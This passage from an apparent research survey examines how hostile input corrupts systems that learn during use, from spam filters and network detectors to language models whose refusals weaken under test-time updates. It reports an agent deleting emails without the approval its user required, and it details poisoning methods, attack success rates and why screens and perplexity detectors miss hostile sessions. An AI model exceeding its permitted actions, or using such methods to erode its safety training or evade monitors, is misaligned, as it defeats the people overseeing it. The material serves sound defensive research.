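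The approximation leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose moving one weight by d changes log p by 2d + 10d². At d = 0.01, the formula predicts a change of 0.02 and the true change is 0.021. At d = 0.5, it predicts 1 and the true change is 3.5, so the probability rises 33-fold instead of the predicted 2.7-fold. The formula is unreliable for large steps, for a series of steps evaluated with the original gradients, and wherever the inner product is close to zero. A low-rank adapter adds a further error, because changing both of its matrices at once has a combined effect that the first-order term omits.

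A tester could use the formula to screen a small update before applying it, but only against answers the tester has specified. Each answer needs its own gradient, and the screening does not cover harmful answers the tester did not think of.

Memories that are themselves small networks combine features of both cases. Leaving aside any forgetting term, a small difference D between two such memories evolves approximately as:

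D_t ≈ (I - η H_t) D_(t-1)

H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner error. For a linear memory, it reduces to the bracket in the gated delta rule, and the difference cannot grow at ordinary step sizes. For a network with more than one layer, the inner error can have negative curvature in some directions, and the difference grows along them. A half-life measured on a matrix memory therefore does not predict how long a write lasts in a TTT-MLP layer or in Titans.

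### When later text displaces an instruction

An instruction held in a fixed-size memory can fade or suffer interference, like anything else stored there. For example, a user might begin a session with "ask me before you delete anything" and then paste in hundreds of pages. If a purely recurrent model's memory no longer holds that instruction strongly enough to affect the next word, the model will act as if the user had never given it.

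Hybrid models keep the sentence available to their attention layers, but this may not be enough to preserve its effect. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrids of 3 and 4 billion parameters, one of them from the Qwen3.5 family. They had the models process a context containing an instruction, then removed either the attention layers' stored entries or the recurrent state. With only the attention entries, the models could retrieve facts but followed an instruction to answer in a given language about 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state, they kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on that task but could not retrieve any facts.

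In one test, the context told the model to answer only in French. With only the attention entries, the model named French as the required language but kept answering in English. A user who tests a model's memory of a rule by asking it to repeat the rule could therefore wrongly conclude that the model will follow it.

Removing half of a model's memory is unnatural and might itself cause failures. To check this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention entries from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used facts from the first context and the language of the second. The tests used short contexts and covered languages and personas, so they do not show that prohibitions work the same way, or that ordinary later text erases an instruction as completely as the experimenters did.

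Research on text summaries suggests what such a loss could do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that had to get approval before deleting emails. It deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before its software compressed the context into a summary, but in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the approval requirement. Restating the requirement in the next message reduced the number to 13.

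*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of them. Instructions about how to work and what not to do were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Repeated summarization increased the losses, because each new summary was based on an earlier one that had already dropped some constraints.

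A recurrent memory does not write summaries, so these rates do not apply to it. What it keeps depends mainly on what helped to predict text during training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* found that only 1.7% of tokens in a sample of web text completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the same context, so ordinary training gives a model few chances to learn exact recall. One recurrent model could not copy reliably after such training, but it learned to reproduce long passages after training on copying. A memory may therefore lose a rule it had room to keep, and more suitable training might prevent some of these losses.

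An attacker can also cause this loss deliberately. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) showed that hostile input can overwrite much of what a Mamba model has stored, and that attention layers in hybrid models only partly protect against this.

The protection that attention provides also depends on the software keeping the stored entries. In long contexts, these take up far more space than the recurrent state, so operators have a reason to discard some. Li and colleagues compared methods that keep only a tenth of the entries. All the methods preserved an instruction section of up to 256 tokens at the start, but a constraint that a user adds later is not guaranteed to be kept. Li and colleagues' own method ranks entries by their predicted effect on continuations of up to 128 tokens, so it could discard a rule that only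 becomes relevant thousands of tokens later.

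## Online learners corrupted by their users before language models

Spam filters and network intrusion detectors learned from live data long before language models did, and some of the people supplying that data wanted the systems to fail. Computer scientists began measuring the possible damage in the 2000s. Some of the systems they studied were simple enough that researchers could calculate how many hostile inputs an attacker would need, which is much harder to do for a language model.

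### Attacks on the learning itself

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on machine learning systems. A causative attack influences what the system learns, while an exploratory attack only probes for mistakes the system already makes. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that people stop using it. Any of these attacks can target one case or be indiscriminate.

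Someone who rewords a request until a frozen language model answers it is making an exploratory attack. If the model changes its weights while it reads, the same person can make a causative attack, which uses the input to alter the model itself. Barreno and colleagues warn that continuous learning may make causative attacks easier, because an attacker can shape each change, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

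An older theorem by Kearns and Li shows that, to keep its error rate at e, a learner generally needs the attacker's share of the training data to stay below e / (1 + e). For an error rate of 1%, that limit is just under 1% of the data. This limits what any learner can guarantee, and a practical learner can do much worse.

### One spam filter for a whole organisation

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, for example every week. The filter gives each word w a score:

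P(w) = H s_w / (H s_w + S h_w)

H and S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training set, and h_w and s_w are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word with a score near 1 suggests spam. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. It labels messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

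The attacker sends emails that each contain a large part of the dictionary. The filter correctly trains on them as spam, which raises the spam scores of ordinary words. For example, if the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and 5 of the spam messages has a score of 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word, its score rises to 0.68. The attacker doesn't need to mislabel any messages or have access to the filter.

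In the experiments, each attack message contained 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker's share of the data can therefore be small when measured in messages but large when measured in words, which also matters for a language model that updates on every token.

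Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted version, in which the attacker tries to make the filter hide one particular email. A contractor might send spam containing the names of a competitor's company, products and staff, so that the filter later hides the competitor's bid. The attack changed the classification of 60% of the target emails when the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. Most other mail is unaffected, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

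### Gradual corruption of a network detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors traffic across a large network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across all the links. The detector treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit.

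An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic can prepare by sending junk data along the same route. Traffic on the route then varies so much that PCA treats the variation as one of the normal patterns, and the later flood fits that pattern. In tests, a detector trained on clean data missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the miss rate to 24%.

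The attacker can also increase the junk traffic slowly, which the researchers called a Boiling Frog attack. Each retraining uses data that the attacker has already contaminated, so the detector tolerates a little more junk traffic the next time. When the volume rose by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Comparing each week's model with the previous week's would show only a small change.

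The researchers' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which are estimates, such as the median, that a few extreme values cannot move far. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. If someone changes the 5 to 500, the mean rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate poisoning made the original detector little better than random guessing, while ANTIDOTE remained much more accurate. When nobody was attacking, ANTIDOTE was only slightly less accurate than the original. Robust statistics have a limit, however, because hostile values can move even the median far once they outnumber honest ones.

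### How far hostile data can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the speed of a gradual attack on a simpler detector. The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point and stores c, the average of the training points. If a new point x lies within a fixed distance r of c, the detector classifies it as normal and uses it to update c. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and leaves c unchanged.

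Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point that lies outside its radius r. The attacker's best choice is to send points exactly r from the current centre, in the direction of the harmful point. The detector accepts each one, and the centre moves a little closer to the harmful point.

How far the centre moves depends on how many past points the detector keeps. Let n be the number of original training points and i the number of hostile points. If the detector keeps every point, successive hostile points move the centre by r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on, because each new point is a smaller part of the total. These steps add up to about r ln(1 + i/n). If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points, each hostile point moves the centre by r/n, for a total of ri/n. The table shows how many hostile points the attacker needs when n = 1,000.

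| Shift of the centre | All points kept | Fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | about 200 | 180 |
| 1r | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3r | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5r | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

A detector that keeps all its past data is harder to shift because the attacker's own earlier points slow the centre's movement. A fixed window removes this resistance by discarding old points. Discarding them keeps the detector up to date with changes in normal traffic, but also makes a large shift much easier. A larger window slows both the attack and the detector's adaptation.

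Kloft and Laskov tested a rule in which the detector discards the stored point most similar to the new one, to keep the window varied. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of hostile points, and with data in many dimensions it moved faster than under the simple fixed-window rule.

Forgetting makes almost no difference for small shifts, though, so long memory protects only against attacks that need a large one. When 20 real web exploits were measured against a detector trained on ordinary web requests, all of them lay between 0.06r and 0.18r outside the boundary. An attacker could shift either kind of detector that far with about 200 points, as the first row of the table shows.

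#### When honest data arrives too

The table assumes that every new point is hostile. Now suppose that hostile points make up a share p of the data, and that honest points still average out at the original centre. If the centre has shifted by d, a hostile point moves it forward by r/n and an honest point moves it back by d/n on average. The shift stops growing when the two effects balance:

p r = (1 - p) d, so d = r p / (1 - p)

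An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.05r, however long the attack continues. With 20% of the data the limit is 0.25r, and with 75% it is 3r. As long as some of the data is honest, these limits are the same whether the detector forgets old points or keeps every point, although the centre approaches them more slowly if the detector keeps every point.

By this formula, the 20 exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations closely matched these predictions. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. On a busy website, even 5% of all requests could be expensive to generate.

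These results depend on several assumptions. Kloft and Laskov cautiously assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, though a real attacker usually knows less. They also assume, in the defender's favour, that the detector starts with clean data, its radius never changes, and the average of honest traffic stays the same. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because operators update a detector precisely when they expect normal traffic to change, and such changes can move the centre without any attacker.

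The formula also holds only while the detector accepts honest points, which it would stop doing after a large shift. If honest traffic lies within r of the original centre and the centre has moved by 3r, every honest point is at least 2r from the new centre, so the detector rejects all of them. No honest data then remains to move the centre back, and an operator has to restore an earlier version. But a sudden rise in false alarms is easy to notice, and Kloft and Laskov based their defence on it.

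### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to reject training data that does damage. Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter much worse. In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

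The margin between dictionary attack messages and ordinary spam was modest. Out of 50 test messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam could reduce it by as many as 4.4. The test filters were also trained on only 20 messages, so each one had far more influence than it would among 10,000. RONI failed completely against the targeted attack because it detects only harm to messages in its test set, and the targeted attack harms only the classification of a future email that the set doesn't contain.

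A second method from the same study adjusts the score thresholds to fit the current training data. Under the dictionary attack, the adjusted filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam. But it classified almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the total, so users would have had to sort most of that spam themselves.

Robust statistics avoid both problems when the attacker controls a minority of the data, and ANTIDOTE's small loss of performance on clean traffic is encouraging. But a method that gives unusual data less weight can't always distinguish an attack from a real change. The first week of traffic from a company's new office, for example, may look just like junk sent along a new route. Barreno and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a learner that relies more on prior assumptions is harder for an attacker to change but learns less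 from legitimate data. Adding randomness to the decision boundary also makes attacks harder, but it raises the ordinary error rate.

Operators can also delay learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for, say, 24 hours and checking how many false alarms the updated detector would raise before applying the update. If the false alarm rate passes a limit, the operator switches updates off. In their tests, 0.5% was a workable limit. A much lower limit would have kept updates off almost permanently, and a high one would have let attacks through. With a 24-hour delay, the detector is always up to a day behind, and an attacker who only wants it to become outdated could trigger the limit on purpose.

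Updating in batches also limits the speed of an attack. Between updates, the detector accepts only points within r of the current centre, so their average is also within r, and no single update can move the centre by more than r. If the detector updates once a day, a shift of 3r takes at least three days, even if the attacker sends a million points an hour. If it updates after every point, the only limit is how fast the attacker can send data.

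Attackers can also target the systems that decide when to retrain. Malware classifiers, for example, often work alongside a separate drift detector that looks for changes in the data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out that researchers have mostly attacked the classifiers, and that it is unclear how the same attacks affect the classifier and detector together.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. There is little public evidence about how Tay learned, although people often cite it as an example of a model that its users corrupted.

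In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability. He did not say what the vulnerability was, or whether the conversations had changed Tay's weights. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The strongest evidence of learning is the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In the same sentence, Microsoft promised a more personalised experience, so the claim could describe separate memories for each user rather than changes to Tay's weights.

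Other accounts go further. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), published the day after Tay's release, called the bot an experiment in "real-time machine learning". A case record from MITRE, a US research organisation, reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, states that users skewed Tay's dataset by having it repeat language through a "repeat after me" command, and that its algorithms then learned to produce the same kind of language unprompted.

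At least three mechanisms could explain the posts. Tay could have repeated a user's words on command, which requires no learning. It could have kept earlier messages in a temporary context or a memory for that user. Or Microsoft could have used the conversations to update a model shared by all users. Only shared learning would resemble the SpamBayes attack, and the best evidence for it would be offensive posts to users who had not asked for them. According to the MITRE record, Tay sent such posts, but Microsoft published no update rule, no count of hostile messages and no comparison with a frozen copy of Tay.

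Tay therefore shows that a coordinated group can make a public chatbot behave badly within a day. It provides no figure for the share of data that users must control to corrupt a model's weights. Microsoft's only documented defence was to switch Tay off. Even so, a memorandum by INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning.

### Which conditions carry over to language models

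A memory layer can follow the same update rule as the moving average. If a gated delta layer repeatedly receives the same unit-length key, with a writing strength of 1/n and the gate at one, each write moves the stored content towards the new value by 1/n of the difference, exactly as in the fixed-window detector. The layer then has the same trade-off between staying current and being hard to move.

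The detector ignores any point too far from its centre, but a memory layer has no such fixed radius. It can write every token it reads, and Titans makes its largest writes for the most surprising tokens. The slow weights learned to limit the strength of each write because this improved predictions, but their training may never have included text written to exploit them.

The exact numbers do not carry over to language models. Kloft and Laskov could measure how far each exploit lay from the boundary. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a language model's memory must change before the model stops refusing a dangerous request, and the effect of a write to that memory passes through many other layers before reaching the answer. The SpamBayes figure of 1% is also specific to a filter that counts words and treats each one separately.

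Whether users share what the model learns matters more than any of these figures. SpamBayes was vulnerable because one outsider's email changed the filter for everyone in the organisation. A session adapter, or a memory layer that resets after each session, confines the damage to one conversation. But the user may supply nearly all the text in that conversation, so there is little honest data from others to correct the memory. Corrupting that one conversation may be enough for someone who wants harmful instructions from the model.

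Users can also be the victims of attacks in their own sessions. If an assistant reads a hostile 50,000-token web page during a 60,000-token session, whoever wrote the page has supplied 83% of the input. In the moving-average model, that share could shift the centre by as much as 5r.

The targeted attack on SpamBayes suggests that a large service with shared updates can be vulnerable even though a single attacker usually supplies only a small share of the data. An attacker who supplies a tiny part of all conversations may still supply most of those that mention a particular small company or an unusual chemical, so averaging over all users doesn't protect subjects that few honest users discuss.

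Separate learning for each user also has drawbacks. Barreno and colleagues note that a detector trained at a single site has less data and cannot learn from attacks seen elsewhere. A shared detector adapts faster, but anyone with access to it can test whether an attack will work before using it on someone else. Similarly, an attacker with an ordinary account on a shared language model could check whether earlier messages had changed its answers.

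Some of these risks don't depend on weight updates. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who change an agent's later behaviour by getting it to store instructions in its memory. This attack also works on a model with frozen weights.

The defences are easiest to transfer when updates are shared and infrequent. An operator could collect a day's conversations, screen them, update a copy of the model, and compare the copy's answers with the current version's on a fixed set of requests. Adapted to this test, Kloft and Laskov's rule would stop updates once the number of worse answers passed a limit. A memory layer changes at every token, which leaves no time to run such a test between writes.

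## Loss of safety training through updates at inference

Before researchers studied updates during use, they knew that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a customer's own examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that harmful examples could undo safety training and that even harmless instruction data could weaken it (recounted in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that some harmless data does more damage than others. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal activations or gradients can substantially increase its compliance with harmful requests.

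In those studies, someone deliberately trained the model and usually supplied the answers it should give. An update during use may be a single gradient step on whatever the user typed. Such an update can still weaken refusals, but the effect varies with the text, the model and the training objective.

### Training on the request alone

Antonelli and colleagues tested a mild case, in which a model trains on the text of a request before answering it. This training makes the request's words more predictable to the model and uses no example answer. Because the requests were harmful, the test does not show what happens when a model trains on harmless text.

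The study ran its 50 harmful requests on seven open models, training a new LoRA adapter on each request for 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps. According to its summary, average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17%, but the results for individual models are less consistent.

| ASR@10 (%) by number of steps | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
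| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The 17% is the average of each model's highest result, so it combines results from different step counts. When every model takes the same number of steps, the average peaks at 12.9% after one step and falls to 5.7% after ten.

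Picking the highest of four results also inflates the figure, because each result varies by chance. If a model's true rate stayed at 4%, the highest of four independent tests with 50 requests each would average about 7%. Chance could therefore explain the 8% for Llama3 70B, but not the 38% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Antonelli and colleagues used different settings for each step count, so the table does not show that further training restores refusals. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ten-step runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the one-step runs. The researchers had also chosen the settings to suit a different, more hostile test.

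Most individual answers remained safe. Even with each model's most harmful setting, an average of 8.0% of all sampled answers were harmful, up from 1.2% without updates.

Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B barely changed on these 50 requests. Nobody tuned the settings for these two models separately, so better settings might have had a larger effect. But the same settings did change both models when the training text was a few examples chosen to encourage compliance, with ASR@10 reaching 94% for Llama3 70B and 78% for Qwen3 32B.

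The larger models' resistance also depended on the requests. On a set of 48 tasks about weapons and illegal drugs, training on the request alone raised ASR@10 for Qwen3 32B from 10% (5 tasks) to 25% (12 tasks). Llama3 70B never answered more than one of the 48. A developer who tested only the first set of requests would have concluded that Qwen3 32B was safe to update this way.

The updates also made some models less likely to refuse harmless questions. Llama3 8B refused harmless questions on sensitive topics 30% of the time before any update and 10% of the time after two LoRA steps on the question. The same number of steps raised its ASR@10 on harmful requests from 2% to 22%, so the updates seem to have weakened its general tendency to refuse.

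Training a model on hostile examples can weaken its safety far more than putting such examples into the conversation. When Antonelli and colleagues put five hostile examples into the conversation and left the weights frozen, average ASR@10 was 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every request. When they instead trained the models on hostile examples for five steps, the average was 94.9%.

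In tests on two models through a commercial fine-tuning service, training on the request alone produced no harmful answers from either model. Training on hostile examples made the larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, answer every request at least once in ten attempts.

### Broken answers that look like compliance

The broken answers that judges mistake for compliance often begin by agreeing to help and then contain nothing useful. To measure this error, Antonelli and colleagues took 300 answers that people had already labelled and added 50 broken ones from their own experiments. The standard judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, which is the 13-point error mentioned earlier. The size of the error depends on the share of broken answers, and it could be much larger in a test where half the answers were broken.

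Antonelli and colleagues' remedy is to check separately whether an answer has any real content. Simple rules, such as a limit on repetition, caught 45 of the 50 broken answers. A second language model caught all 50, but at first it also rejected genuine answers that the benchmark had cut short. After they told it to ignore the truncation, overall accuracy was 92.3%. The rise from 4% to 17% already excludes broken answers.

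This correction makes ASR a better measure of harm, but a low ASR can then mean either that the model refuses or that it no longer works. Testers can tell which by also reporting the share of broken answers and the model's performance on harmless tasks.

### The same messages with updates on and off

In a long conversation, a model may comply because of what the conversation contains, whether or not its weights change. To separate this effect from that of weight updates, Feng and colleagues ran every conversation twice, once with a session adapter that learned from the user's messages and once as a frozen control with the same messages and settings but no updates.

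The experiment used 100 conversations of 12 user messages, each designed to end with the model answering a harmful request. After each of the first 11 messages, the service answered and then took one gradient step on that message. It never trained on the model's answers or on the final request. The user needed only ordinary chat access and supplied no example answers for training.

With updates on, the share of final requests that received a harmful answer rose on all four models. The average rise was 13.00 percentage points with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and 22.25 points for ASR@10.

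Much of the risk came from the conversations themselves. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B gave a harmful answer to 59% of the final requests with its weights frozen and to 72% with updates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 15% to 31%. Reporting only the results with updates would have overstated the harm they caused.

Feng and colleagues then had the service train the adapter on other text, while the model still received and answered the original messages. The table shows the results with ten sampled answers.

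| ASR@10 (%) | No updates | Original messages | Harmless text, same topic | Harmful text, other topic | Harmless text, other topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 85 | 64 | 72 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 85 | 66 | 74 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 51 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19 | 43 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Average | 43.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 | 48.3 | 43.5 |

Each replacement removed most of the rise. On average, training on harmless text made almost no difference compared with the frozen control, although results for individual models moved by up to 11 points in either direction. Whether gradient steps weaken refusals therefore depends on the text. The large rise required text that was both harmful and on the same topic as the final request, which fits the first-order formula for how one update affects another answer.

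Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The 11 small steps here are much less training than a typical fine-tuning run, and the harmless text consisted only of questions or instructions, without answers for the model to imitate. The result is therefore good evidence about short sessions but weak evidence about an adapter that learns for weeks.

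Updates did not help every kind of hostile conversation either. In two other sets, where the earlier messages avoided explicit harmful requests, updates changed ASR@10 by between -16 and +4 points in one set and by no more than 2.5 points in the other.

#### The adapter and the conversation

The frozen control measures the total effect of updates, which can influence the final answer in two ways. The adapter changes how the model processes the last request, and it has also changed the model's earlier answers, which are still in the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated these two effects on Qwen3-8B by combining the adapter from one run with the conversation from another. Each cell gives the ASR with greedy decoding, followed by ASR@10.

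| Conversation before the final request | Adapter removed | Adapter present |
|---|---|---|
| From the run without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the run with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

With no conversation in the context, the adapter raised ASR@10 from 5% to 35%, so the updates themselves had weakened the model's refusals.

The conversation also carried some of the effect. If an operator deletes the adapter just before the final request but keeps the conversation, which still contains the answers that the changed weights produced, ASR@10 is 80%, compared with 67% if the adapter had never existed.

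The adapter's effect was mostly specific to its own session. Without any conversation, the model gave a harmful greedy answer to 8% of the requests that matched the adapter's session and to 2.1% of the others. The hostile examples in the study by Antonelli and colleagues had a much broader effect. Training on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, usually also raised ASR@10 above 85% in the other categories.

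The training text may explain this difference. Antonelli and colleagues trained models on examples of compliance, which could teach a general habit of complying, while Feng and colleagues trained them only on users' messages. The two studies also used different settings and numbers of examples, so this explanation is untested.

### When updates reward agreement

The updates in these two studies make a text more predictable to the model. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that instead rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The model answers a question many times, the software treats the most common final answer as correct, and the update makes responses with that answer more likely. The method is attractive for improving a model's reasoning on new problems because it needs no answer key.

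Khattar and colleagues applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, usually for 250 steps of eight questions each. This is much more training than a 12-message session involves, and the changes accumulated across questions.

Training only on competition maths left harmful compliance mostly unchanged. Across five models and three collections of hostile prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) changed by between -6 and +2 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, Llama-3B's ASR fell from 35% to 5%. Changes of two or three points mean little, because the starting rate for the same model and collection differed by as much as 18 points between experiments.

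When Khattar and colleagues mixed 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts into the maths questions, ASR on one collection rose for all five models, including from 4% to 20% for Llama-3B and from 1% to 3% for Llama-8B. They attribute the rise to updates that rewarded following instructions, which also made the models more likely to follow harmful ones. Harmless text weakened refusals here, as it had in the older fine-tuning research, unlike in the 11-step sessions.

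Including harmful prompts in the update could strengthen refusals. The update rewards the majority answer among the model's samples, so it rewards refusal when most of the samples are refusals. The attack success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons. It rose in one, from 82% to 94%, where the model had already complied with most of the prompts, so the update rewarded compliance.

Part of this asymmetry arises because the software took the last word or number of each answer as the model's vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so their votes usually match, while harmful answers end in many different ways. The method therefore rewarded refusals more consistently than compliance. Counting votes differently could change the balance, even with the same model and prompts.

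The stronger refusals came with worse reasoning. Llama-3B solved 22.0% of the maths problems before training and 31.5% after training on maths alone, but only 18.1% when one collection of harmful prompts was mixed in. With another mixture, Llama-8B's score fell to 0%. Some models began to reuse stock phrases, and Llama-1B often answered 0 whatever the question.

These failures make the fall in ASR less reassuring, because a model that gives stock replies also won't provide harmful instructions. Some models may have become more cautious, while others may have become worse at answering.

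Khattar and colleagues also designed hostile inputs to exploit the reward. After Llama-8B trained on them, its attack success rate on a collection that had barely affected it before reached 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. A simple filter that rewarded only numerical answers protected one model from ordinary harmful prompts but not from the specially designed ones.

### Screening inputs and checking the weights

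A provider can inspect a message before the model learns from it, or inspect the weights afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried both on their 100 hostile conversations.

The input screen was Qwen3Guard, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The session ended at the first unsafe label. Screening stopped all 100 conversations before the final request, after 6.56 messages on average. By then the adapter had learned from five or six messages, so ending the session and deleting the adapter is safer than skipping only the flagged message.

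The replacement experiments help explain this success. The updates did the most damage when the text was openly harmful and on the same topic as the final request, and a screening model is trained to recognise openly harmful text. Conversations that avoided such text were harder to recognise, but the updates made them little more effective.

However, Feng and colleagues wrote the conversations in advance, without adjusting them to get past the screen. A determined user could look for messages that pass the screen and still change the adapter.

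Screening can also disrupt ordinary use. Even if only 1% of harmless messages set off a false alarm, about 10% of harmless sessions with 11 messages would contain at least one. Rather than end all of these sessions, a provider could continue to answer after a weak warning but stop updating the adapter, which would lose some adaptation. Stopping updates would remove the added risk from further updates, but not the risk from the conversation itself, which was already high for the two Qwen models.

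Long inputs are harder to screen. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how well screening models detect unsafe content in texts of different lengths. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words or tokens, detection of unsafe content fell by about 50% on average, while recognition of safe content hardly changed. This happened mainly because the unsafe passage became a smaller share of the text. Splitting a document into short pieces would reduce this effect but could hide a harmful meaning that only appears when the pieces are read together.

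The second defence looks for signs of damage in the updated weights. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant answer. If an update makes these openings less surprising, it may have weakened the model's refusals. For each pair, the detector subtracts the perplexity after the update from the perplexity before it. The score is then:

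d = (average fall in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the falls)

The provider flags an update if d exceeds a threshold set for that model. In tests with hostile examples on four models, the detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of harmless ones.

With the published threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged none of the 100 hostile sessions from Feng and colleagues, although 73 of them had ended in a harmful answer. With a new threshold chosen from half of the sessions, it still missed every hostile session in the other half.

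The formula makes a narrow change hard to detect. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one pair by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average fall is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 0.1. If that pair's perplexity falls by 1,000 instead, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 100, so d is still 0.1. A change that affects only one of the 100 pairs therefore cannot reach a threshold of 0.77, however large it is. The adapters in these sessions mainly affected one request each, so their effect across the whole set was too uneven to reach the threshold.

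Feng and colleagues also tested a version that checked the weights after every message and used the highest score in the session. At the published threshold, it flagged 80% of the hostile sessions and 81% of 400 ordinary ones, so it did not distinguish hostile sessions from ordinary ones. With a threshold that allowed up to 10% false alarms in calibration, it caught only 6 of the 50 hostile sessions set aside for testing.

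The perplexity detector can still be useful where the harm is broad, as it is after training on examples of compliance, but an update that passes may still be unsafe. For short chat sessions, the evidence favours screening each message before the model learns from it.

### Trained memory layers

All of these experiments changed a model's ordinary weights or an added adapter. Searches of research preprints in October 2026 found no test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests after inference has updated a trained memory layer, such as Gated DeltaNet, a TTT layer or Titans. This gap is important because released Qwen models already use such layers.

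The closest work examines where refusals arise in recurrent models. In transformers, a single direction in the model's internal activations largely controls refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found a similar direction in Falcon-Mamba, a purely recurrent model, and in Zamba2, a recurrent-transformer hybrid. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, another recurrent model.

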